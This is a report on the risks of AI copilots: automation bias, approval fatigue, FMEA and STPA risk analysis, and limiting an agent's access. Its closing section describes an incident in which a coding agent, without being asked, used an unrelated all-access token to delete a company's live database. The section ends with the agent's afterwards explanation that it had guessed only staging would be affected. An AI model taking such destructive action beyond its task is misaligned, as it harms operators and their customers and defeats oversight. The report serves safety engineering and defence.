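Most of the controlled evidence on professionals comes from medicine. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They were free to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), whose suggestions were error-free for one group and included some deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not fully protect them, but it may have helped; the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

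A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, allowed for this by having 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in the same 20 images twice, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

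In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. The copilot produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it agreed with it 55.8% of the time, and doctors who did not see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The advice therefore accounts for at most the difference of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

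The copilot also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. This probably overstates the benefit in a real clinic, because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

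The effect was much smaller in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where people identified aircraft with an AI's help. Cadets at the United States Military Academy followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, and members of the general public did so 9.0% of the time. Because results vary this much, a team cannot rely on a published rate and has to measure how often its own users catch the copilot's errors.

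*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some reassuring evidence from real clinics. Researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation, and did little better than chance. The doctors were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale, but a comparison of overall patterns could still miss a few wrong suggestions that the doctors accepted.

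Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more when they saw the recommendation before forming their own view. But deciding first gives up much of the time a copilot saves, so it suits a diagnosis better than a routine email. Explanations are a less dependable remedy because they can increase over-reliance, and they help mainly when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

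In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. As a warning, one group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But warnings were often justified because half the recommendations were wrong. If only one in 200 were wrong, most warnings might be false alarms, and physicians could learn to ignore them.

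### What checking costs

A language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so a reader has to redo part of the work to tell them apart. People often avoid that effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work.

Programmers report similar habits. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, while 73.3% said they ran the code and looked at the output, which can miss faults that the run does not trigger. All but one respondent had at some time accepted AI code that later revealed a subtle bug, though careful readers reported this less often. These are self-reports, and most programmers have probably approved a colleague's faulty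 code too. Developers interviewed for *AI-Generated Code Issues* often responded by asking for code in small steps they could review one at a time.

The Deloitte Australia report that Pan and colleagues cite contained invented references, which shows what can happen when review leaves out a simple but tedious check. Anyone who searched for the invented works would have failed to find them, but someone had to search for every reference. At three minutes each, 150 references would take seven and a half hours, and a reviewer reading for the argument has little reason to stop at a plausible title. Whether a reviewer skipped the check or assumed that a colleague had done it, the fix is to make a named person responsible for opening each source.

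Surveys that link outages to AI-written code need careful reading. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on one commissioned by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of 300 senior engineering leaders at large companies, 81% said their organisation had suffered an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

That figure counts organisations, so a company with one such incident among thousands of changes counts the same as a company with fifty incidents. As AI writes more of the code, more incidents will involve it even if its code is no worse than people's. To show that AI is the cause, we would need to compare failure rates for AI-written and human-written changes of similar difficulty. The survey also estimates that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it. That estimate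 is more relevant to review, but it also lacks a comparison with human-written code.

### The clinical copilot in Nairobi

People can also reject good advice. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a copilot called AI Consult that uses GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but does not have to change anything in response.

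*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who didn't. It covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visit records without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

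Clinicians received training but little further encouragement in the first month. At the start, they left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as in the comparison group, whose software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool and coach others. It also showed clinicians their own rates of unresolved alerts and how they compared with their peers, and praised those who did well. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

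| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors in the first month could have been chance. The later reductions were too large for that, but coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Penda had also made the software faster, because alerts had been arriving too late to be useful, and had changed the rules for when to raise them. The physicians judged only written records, and when two of them rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

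In a later randomised trial of the same copilot, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured outcomes for 9,691 patients under 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. But experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded with the tool as better. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and some of the researchers worked at Penda.

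This trial added no incentives to use the copilot. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 28.4% of these decisions justified.

The two studies don't show whether coaching would have helped the patients, because they measured different outcomes and treatment failure was so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The evidence does suggest that coaching and better software can together get staff to act on more alerts. However, the experts judged about 4% of the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A manager who rewards staff simply for clearing alerts also rewards them for accepting that 4%, and the damage would be greater with a less accurate copilot. It would be safer to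 review a sample of decisions and give equal credit for correctly refusing advice.

### Approval fatigue

Copilots that can take actions often ask permission before each step, and users tire of answering. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both. We can't tell from these reports how often approval prevented damage, because nobody files a report when it works.

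Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue more than trust. If a harness stopped showing deletion prompts because a user had approved the last fifty, it could be acting without the user's real consent. Attackers can also benefit from this fatigue, and Microsoft's red team found that human approval was often an unreliable safeguard.

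### Designing an approval request

Microsoft recommends scaling approval to how easily someone can reverse an action and how much damage it could do. Applied to the example assistant, that might look like this:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Search files or draft a mail | Nothing to undo | None |
| Move a file to a recycle bin | Yes, for a limited time | None, but show a notice with an "undo" button |
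| Send mail to one colleague | No, but the harm is usually small | Show the recipient, text and attachments |
| Send mail outside the company | No | Ask separately and highlight the outside addresses |
| Delete a file permanently | No | Ask separately and name each file |

If the assistant asked before every step and a typical request took four steps, each user would face 40 prompts a day. The table's rules remove most of those prompts. Technical limits that make an action reversible protect users better than a prompt, because even an attentive person will miss some rare errors.

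A single approval request, such as "Update the travel policy for Leeds", may cover one email and two permanent deletions. A user who wants the email sent could approve all three without thinking about the files. Asking for approval of every step separately would bring back approval fatigue, so it makes sense to separate only the steps that are hard to reverse.

Some actions cause harm only in combination, and the information needed to judge one may not be in the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). Suppose the assistant copies a client list into a shared folder and later asks to give a supplier access to that folder. The second request looks routine unless the approval prompt also mentions the list.

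Microsoft also advises building the approval request from the actual tool call, because the model's description of the call may be wrong or may repeat an attacker's wording. Displaying the raw call is not enough, because a command to run a setup script looks harmless, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show just the raw call, on a single line.

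The harness should therefore tell the user what the call will do. Instead of "Tidy up old policies?", it should ask "Permanently delete Travel Policy 2024 and Travel Policy 2025? You cannot recover these files", which gives the user something to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from the action. The harness must then run exactly the call it displayed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work showing that the executed action can differ from the approved one.

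Fixed rules in the harness should decide when to ask the user for approval, so that the model can't skip this step. Microsoft suggests watching how often approval requests appear, because a burst of them may be an attempt to wear the user down. A team can also estimate how often users catch wrong requests by occasionally inserting a harmless one and counting how many users refuse it. Users should know that such tests happen, and the harness should block the test action even if they approve it.

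## How to carry out a failure mode and effects analysis

Asking users to approve every action would wear them out, so a company has to decide which failures most need an approval prompt, a technical limit or another test. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an established way to decide. A small group lists each way the system can fail, records the causes, effects and controls, and ranks the failures by priority for action.

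The United States armed forces formalised the method in 1949, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025). NASA and the car industry later adopted it, and it has since spread to other manufacturers and to hospitals.

### The boundary, the people and the map

The group sets the boundary first, because one team's failure mode can be another team's cause. Suppose the makers of the example assistant analyse requests to find, send or delete company documents. The boundary runs from the user's request to the moment an answer appears or an action takes effect. The document store, the permissions and the approving user are inside it. The model's training is outside because the company can't change it, although the group may still list a supplier's update as a cause.

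The group also writes down the operating conditions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that without these limits on use, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks.

The participants should together know every part of the system. For the example assistant, that means the engineer responsible for the harness, the administrator who sets permissions, a security specialist, someone from the department that writes the policies, and at least one person who uses the assistant every day. One of them, or an outsider, leads the discussion and keeps the record. Someone present must also have the authority to assign work.

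A failure mode and effects analysis may take only a few hours, but teams can struggle to find the time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's introduction in a Finnish children's hospital. Teams of three to six people completed eight analyses, each in two to four hours of meetings. They identified 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. Staff had proposed 19 analyses, but seven never took place because the participants had no time.

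The group then maps the path of a request through the prompt, the search, the model, the tools, the approval screen and the user, marking each handover between two parts separately. Younus and colleagues report that FMEA tends to overlook failures at these handovers, since each specialist looks mainly at one part. In the example assistant, the search may pass on the text of a policy without its revision date. The approval screen may show the user a name while the mail tool uses an address, and two people may share that name.

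### Filling in the worksheet

For each part and handover, the group asks how it could give a wrong result, give none, or act at the wrong time. The published lists of failure modes described earlier are a good starting point. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) adds 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from the software site GitHub. Pan and colleagues come closest to a ready-made worksheet with their "AI-FMEA" table, which gives causes, signals and controls for twelve failure modes. The signals and controls look like this in condensed form:

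| Failure mode | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in users, policies or documents | More errors on fixed test questions | Monitoring and targeted retests |
| Brittleness | Rewording a question changes the answer | Fixed formats and a safe fallback |
| Overconfidence | Confident answers turn out to be wrong | Declining, or passing the question to a person |
| Hallucination | Sources are missing or contradict the answer | Finding evidence before writing |
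| Unsound reasoning | Actions differ from the plan, or repeated runs disagree | Checks on the reasoning before any action |
| Unsafe action | The target lies outside the request | Minimal permissions, confirmation and a way to undo |
| Tool failure | Tool errors rise and tasks take more steps | Health checks and automatic cut-offs |
| Corrupted or stale memory | The same unsupported statement keeps returning | Filters on new entries and expiry of old ones |
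| Information loss between agents | Important facts disappear at handoffs | Structured handoffs that include source text |
| Harmful group behaviour among agents | Agents conform or reach deadlock | Arbitration and a record of dissent |
| Hostile content | Software and people read the same page differently | Isolation and checks on where content came from |
| Escape from a test environment | Network traffic crosses the boundary | A list of permitted destinations and automatic isolation |

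The makers of the example assistant could delete the rows about groups of agents and test environments, but they would have to split others. "Unsafe action", for example, covers both a misdirected email and a deleted folder, which need different controls and probably different owners. Pan and colleagues' table also has no column for effects or severity, because both depend on where the copilot is used.

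Three lines of the finished worksheet might read as follows:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Signal | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an outdated travel policy as the current one | The old version is still in the document store | An employee books a hotel that the company won't fully refund | The source is older than the policy in force | The answer links to its source |
| Sends a confidential email to the wrong person | Two contacts have similar names | A stranger reads salary data | The recipient has no previous connection with the subject | The user sees the recipient's name before sending |
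| Permanently deletes a folder that somebody needs | The folder holds other files besides the old policies | The only copy of a contract disappears | The deletion includes files that the request didn't cover | The user confirms a prompt that names the folder |

If a failure mode has several causes, each cause gets its own line. The last column should contain only controls that already work. All three lines rely partly on the user, and evidence on automation bias suggests that "the user will notice" is a weak entry unless the team has measured how often users notice.

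### Why the usual score puts the worst failure last

In the traditional method, the group scores each line from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and difficulty of detection. A high detection score means people will probably not notice the failure before it does harm. The group multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, then works down the list from the highest number.

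| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy answer | 5 | 7 | 6 | 210 |
| Confidential email to the wrong person | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Irreversible folder deletion | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

The deletion has the worst outcome but ranks last by a wide margin, so a team with time to fix only two failures would not get to it.

The fault lies in multiplying ordinal scores, which put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the policy error is 10,000 times as common as the deletion, but the deletion costs 40,000 times as much. On the scales above, these differences in frequency and cost shrink to factors of seven and two respectively, so multiplying the scores ranks rare, disastrous failures below common, minor ones.

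*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes further problems that Bowles had identified earlier. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and very different failures can share one. The misdirected email scores 8 × 3 × 8 = 192, and a minor annoyance that is common and hard to notice also scores 3 × 8 × 8 = 192. One more point of severity would add 64 to the annoyance's score but only 24 to the email's. Those 24 points would still lift the email to 216, ahead of the outdated policy, so the top place on the list can depend on whether someone unsure between 8 and 9 chooses the higher number. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) shows that two scenarios with equal multiplied scores can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

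The detection score also causes problems. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions treating a hazard as less serious just because we can detect it. Detection helps only if it comes early enough for someone to prevent or limit the harm. For example, a user who notices a minute later that a folder has been permanently deleted still can't recover it.

### Ranking by severity first

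The group can fix this simply by sorting the list by severity and using the other two scores only to break ties. The deletion then comes first, the email second and the policy answer third. The group also sets a severity threshold, such as 8. Every failure at or above it needs either a better control or a manager's signed decision to accept the risk, however rare the failure seems.

The car industry has moved in this direction. Its older rules already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its product, according to Quality Digest (2020). In 2019, the American and German industry bodies replaced the product with "action priority", a table that sorts failures into high, medium and low priority. It gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection.

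That table can still miss a rare disaster. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, compared the two systems on 63 possible failures in radiotherapy, scored by nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario. In the main comparison, action priority selected seven failures for attention but left out 11 with a severity of 9. Nine of those 11 also ranked outside the top quarter by product, so only a separate rule, which selected every failure with a severity of 8 or more, caught them.

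Rangel and colleagues nevertheless preferred action priority, which they found faster to use and less sensitive to changes in the list. The severity rule and the product together selected 30 of the 63 failures, and treating about half the list as urgent does little to rank it. But the deletion in the example, with a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 1, closely resembles the failures that action priority left out. For a copilot that can take irreversible actions, the severity rule is therefore worth using, even though it makes the list of urgent failures longer.

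### Ranking by expected cost

Severity alone can't tell a company how much to spend on a repair, or which of ten severe failures to tackle first. For that, the group needs estimates in real units. Pan and colleagues give a simple formula for risk:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

P(violation) is the probability that a request leads to the failure, and E[severity | violation] is the average severity when it does. If the group measures severity in dollars and multiplies the result by the 50,000 requests a day, it gets an expected daily cost.

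| Failure mode | Assumed rate | Failures per day | Average cost of one failure | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy answer | 1 in 500 requests | 100 | $5 | $500 |
| Confidential email to the wrong person | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Irreversible folder deletion | 1 in 5 million | 0.01 | $200,000 | $2,000 |

The deletion now has four times the expected cost of either of the other failures. Frequency and cost can be multiplied because both are actual amounts. The outdated answer occurs 200 times as often as the misdirected email, but the email costs 200 times as much each time, so their expected costs are equal.

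This formula has no separate factor for detection, but detection affects both the rate and the average cost. The rate should count only failures that get past the existing controls. The example assistant makes about one wrong deletion a day, but users can recover nearly all the files, so the rate in the table counts only deletions they can't reverse. The average cost also falls if people notice a failure in time to limit the damage.

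The new order depends on how accurate the estimated rates are. The group can check the rate of outdated answers within days, since a sample of 5,000 requests should contain about ten. But the deletion should happen only once in 100 days, so its rate is little more than a guess. The deletion stays in first place unless its true rate is less than a quarter of that guess. At one in 50 million, it would cost $200 a day and drop to last place, and at one in 500,000 it would cost $20,000 a day. Smaller errors also matter if they occur together. If the deletion is half as common as assumed and outdated answers are twice as common, both cost $1,000 a day.

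Waiting for data won't settle the matter soon. After 100 days without an irreversible deletion, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1.7 million, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 days. The expected cost at that rate would be $6,000 a day. To be 95% confident that the cost is below $500 a day, the company would need about 1,200 days without an irreversible deletion, and by then it would have replaced most of the assistant.

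The average cost is just as uncertain, because severity is heavy-tailed. Suppose 99 in every 100 irreversible deletions cost about $101,000 and one costs $10 million. The average is $200,000, and half of it comes from the worst case. A company that had suffered 20 such deletions would probably not have had a $10 million one, and would estimate the average at about half its true value. It might also survive years of losing $500 a day and then go bankrupt over the one large loss. So a low expected cost is a poor reason to remove a failure from the list once it has passed the severity threshold.

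The formula is more useful for judging a particular repair. Suppose an undo period would let users recover nine in ten of the folders they now lose for good. It would save $1,800 a day on the assumed figures, or $180 if the deletion is ten times as rare as assumed. If the undo period costs $50 a day to run, the company should introduce it in either case, even though it can't say whether the deletion ranks first or last.

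### Owners, deadlines and repeats

For each failure it decides to act on, the group names one owner and sets a deadline. The car industry's procedure, as summarised in VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), also requires the team to confirm that the action worked. Hospitals seem to neglect this step. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues observe that published studies usually recommend actions but seldom report whether failures became less frequent afterwards.

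For the folder deletion, the owner might be the harness engineer, and the proof might be a test in which the assistant deletes a folder and a user restores it a week later. The group should lower a score only when it has such proof, and only the score that the repair affects. An undo period makes the effect less severe, but a clearer prompt can at best make the failure rarer, so the severity stays at 10.

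The group returns to the worksheet after every material change. Each line should name the parts it depends on, so that nobody has to repeat the whole analysis. If the mail supplier renames a field, for example, the group reopens only the lines that involve mail. When the copilot gains a new tool, the group adds lines for it.

When the model changes, the group should review nearly all of the analysis. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, note that an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight while the checks around it remain tuned to the old model. They also describe a slower decline, in which people grant one exception after another and drop alerts that never seem to find anything. No single change seems important enough to prompt a review, so the group should also meet at fixed intervals, perhaps every three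 months. Between meetings, the same severity grades can help to sort live alerts, as Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*.

### When no part has failed

Khlaaf thinks FMEA is the wrong tool for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and fails again whenever the same conditions return. FMEA also examines parts one at a time, so it can miss harm that arises from how they work together.

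The point about random failure is a good reason to distrust occurrence scores, but it doesn't make the list of failures useless. The point about interactions is harder to answer. Mapping the handovers helps, but some failures involve several departments and are visible only when someone looks at those departments together.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts identify who controls what, and what each controller knows. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes four steps, which we can apply to the outdated travel policy.

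1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The loss is that an employee pays for a hotel out of their own pocket. The hazard, a condition that can lead to the loss, is that staff rely on a policy that is no longer in force. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint: the assistant may present a policy as current only if it is in force.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The personnel department decides which policies are in the document store. The assistant decides what the employee reads, the employee decides what to book, and the finance department decides whether to pay. The drawing also shows what each of them hears back.
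3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* The personnel department is supposed to withdraw the old policy. It might not do so, it might withdraw the wrong file, it might act a week late, or it might stop too soon and leave copies on a shared drive.
4. *Explain how they could happen.* The personnel department replaces the policy on the company's website and reasonably believes the old one has gone. The assistant also searches the shared drive, where a copy remains. The finance department refuses the employee's claim and sends them the right policy. Nobody tells the personnel department or the assistant's team, so the next employee gets the same wrong answer.

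Every person and program in this account did their ordinary job. The FMEA worksheet listed an old file as the cause, and the obvious fix was to remove it. STPA also shows that the finance department's refusals never reach anyone who could correct the assistant, and that gap will matter for every other policy too. An FMEA group that included someone from finance might have found this gap, but nothing in the worksheet would have prompted them to look for it.

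Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to analyse an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They found that an order to stop the agent could arrive too late even when no part had broken, because a warning was stuck in a queue or the company's approval procedure was slow. STPA can also account for the weaknesses of human review. For example, *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* includes automation bias among the possible reasons for an unsafe action.

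STPA soon produces more material than a small team can handle. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with only 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Hong and colleagues used a language model to help analyse a simple assistant that recommends walking trails, and merged the resulting 1,159 hazards into 50. STPA can still be worth the effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

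No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried both FMEA and STPA on the same AI system. Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA aside without testing it because it focuses on single components. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) used both methods on text-to-image systems, and each analysis took 10 to 12 hours with either method. Outside generative AI, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both to a car's collision avoidance system and got similar results.

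The case for preferring STPA on copilots therefore rests more on argument than on measurement. STPA also doesn't rank what it finds, as *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* acknowledges, so a team would still need severity scores or expected costs. A team could reasonably use FMEA for the whole list of failures, and STPA for the few most severe ones and any that cross several departments.

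### Missing failures and disputed scores

Critics also object that an FMEA can include only the failures its team thinks of. Shebl and colleagues measured how much two hospital teams in England had missed when they analysed the use of two antibiotics. The hospitals' records for the preceding three years contained 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type in the records.

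Omitted doses were foreseeable, since hospital staff had been reporting them for years. A copilot team can avoid many such oversights by reading its support tickets, complaints and logs before the first meeting. Language models can suggest further entries, but people have to check them. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) report in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* that worksheets drafted by a model were 70–90% accurate, but that the model was unreliable at devising new ways to detect failures.

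For failures that really are unknown, the group can work from the list of tools instead. The harness can run only the functions it has, so the group can ask what the worst result of each one would be, whatever the cause. If the harness cannot permanently delete files, the assistant cannot cause that loss, even through a failure nobody has imagined. This doesn't work for harm done by words, because there is no comparable list of all the bad advice an assistant could give.

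The scores are subjective, and people can disagree widely about them. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that when staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 failure modes separately, their scores for 17 differed by more than five points on at least one scale. The physicists in Rangel and colleagues' study still disagreed after discussion, most of all about detection. Shebl and colleagues found little relation between the teams' estimates of how often failures happened and the number of reports, although hospital staff don't report everything.

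Some of this disagreement comes from vague wording. The Ontario physicists' scores moved closer together after they rewrote the failures as concrete scenarios. Defining the scores also helps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) judges severity partly by how widely the harm could spread and whether anyone can reverse it, which are both easier to agree on than "serious" or "moderate". It also counts how easily people can detect the failure, but an FMEA group should leave this out of severity because FMEA scores detection separately.

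STPA has the same problem. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. But disagreement can be informative if the group records it. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues' teams wrote down only the scores they had agreed on. It is better for each person to score alone first. If the harness engineer scores the misdirected email 2 for difficulty of detection and a daily user scores it 9, the engineer may be thinking of the recipient's name on the approval screen, and the user may know that nobody reads it.

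## Limiting what a copilot can read and do

If the assistant cannot send salary data outside the company, it matters much less whether anybody reads the recipient's name before approving an email. A limit like this holds even when the model misunderstands a request, omits an instruction from a summary or follows an attacker's instructions, because it doesn't depend on the model's output.

### Limits outside the model

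*Least privilege* is the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs. To find the current travel policy, the example assistant needs to search one folder. If it inherits its user's access, it can also delete every file the user owns while answering. The harness could offer the model only a search tool for questions, and add the deletion tool when the user asks for a deletion. It should decide this from the user's own words, before the assistant reads any documents, so that instructions in a hostile document can't give the assistant more tools.

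Programs prove their right to act with a credential, often a *token*, which is a string of characters. Anyone who has the string can use it, and so can an agent that finds it in a file. A token is safer if it works in only one place, permits only certain operations, or expires soon. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, combines these limits for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. According to Railway, the user chooses which projects to share, the app gets one of three levels of access to them, and each access token expires after an hour. Expiry mainly protects against forgotten tokens, since an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour.

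Administrators can easily overlook tokens when they restrict what people can reach. Railway lets some customers limit each employee to certain projects, but Railway's *Access groups* explains that these limits don't apply to a token for the whole workspace, and that administrators should treat such a token as equivalent to their own access.

Software teams usually test changes on a separate copy of the system, often called *staging*, before applying them to the live system, or *production*. This protects production only if no credential accessible from staging also works on production.

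The harness can check an action against fixed rules only if the action passes through it. The service that carries out the action, such as the mail server or file store, is a better place for the most important checks because it receives every command, whichever program sent it. That service can also *stage* changes, which means holding them as a proposal until someone applies them.

Some wrong actions will get through anyway. With an *undo period*, the service hides a deleted item at once but keeps the data for a day or two, so people can reverse the deletion. A backup also has to be *stored apart*, so that a credential that can delete the original can't delete the backup too.

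### How PocketOS lost its live database

PocketOS makes booking software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, and kept its database with Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, described losing that database in April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A few days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

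1. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It ran in the code editor Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model.
2. The agent met a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a Railway *volume*, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
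4. The agent used the token to send a deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services. The API carried out the command at once, without asking for confirmation and without an undo period. Crane says it took nine seconds.
5. The volume held the live data. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

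On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got everything back.

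Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. Like any model's explanation of its own reasoning, it is weaker evidence than the command itself, which both accounts reproduce.

### Where the accounts differ

Crane writes that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so they were useless against this kind of loss. Railway's *Backups* documentation still warned in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable" on screen.

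The recovery shows that a usable copy existed, though Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong live volume with the same API command, and asked whether Railway had a copy. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour undo period applied only in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, so the missing undo period was a danger to people too.

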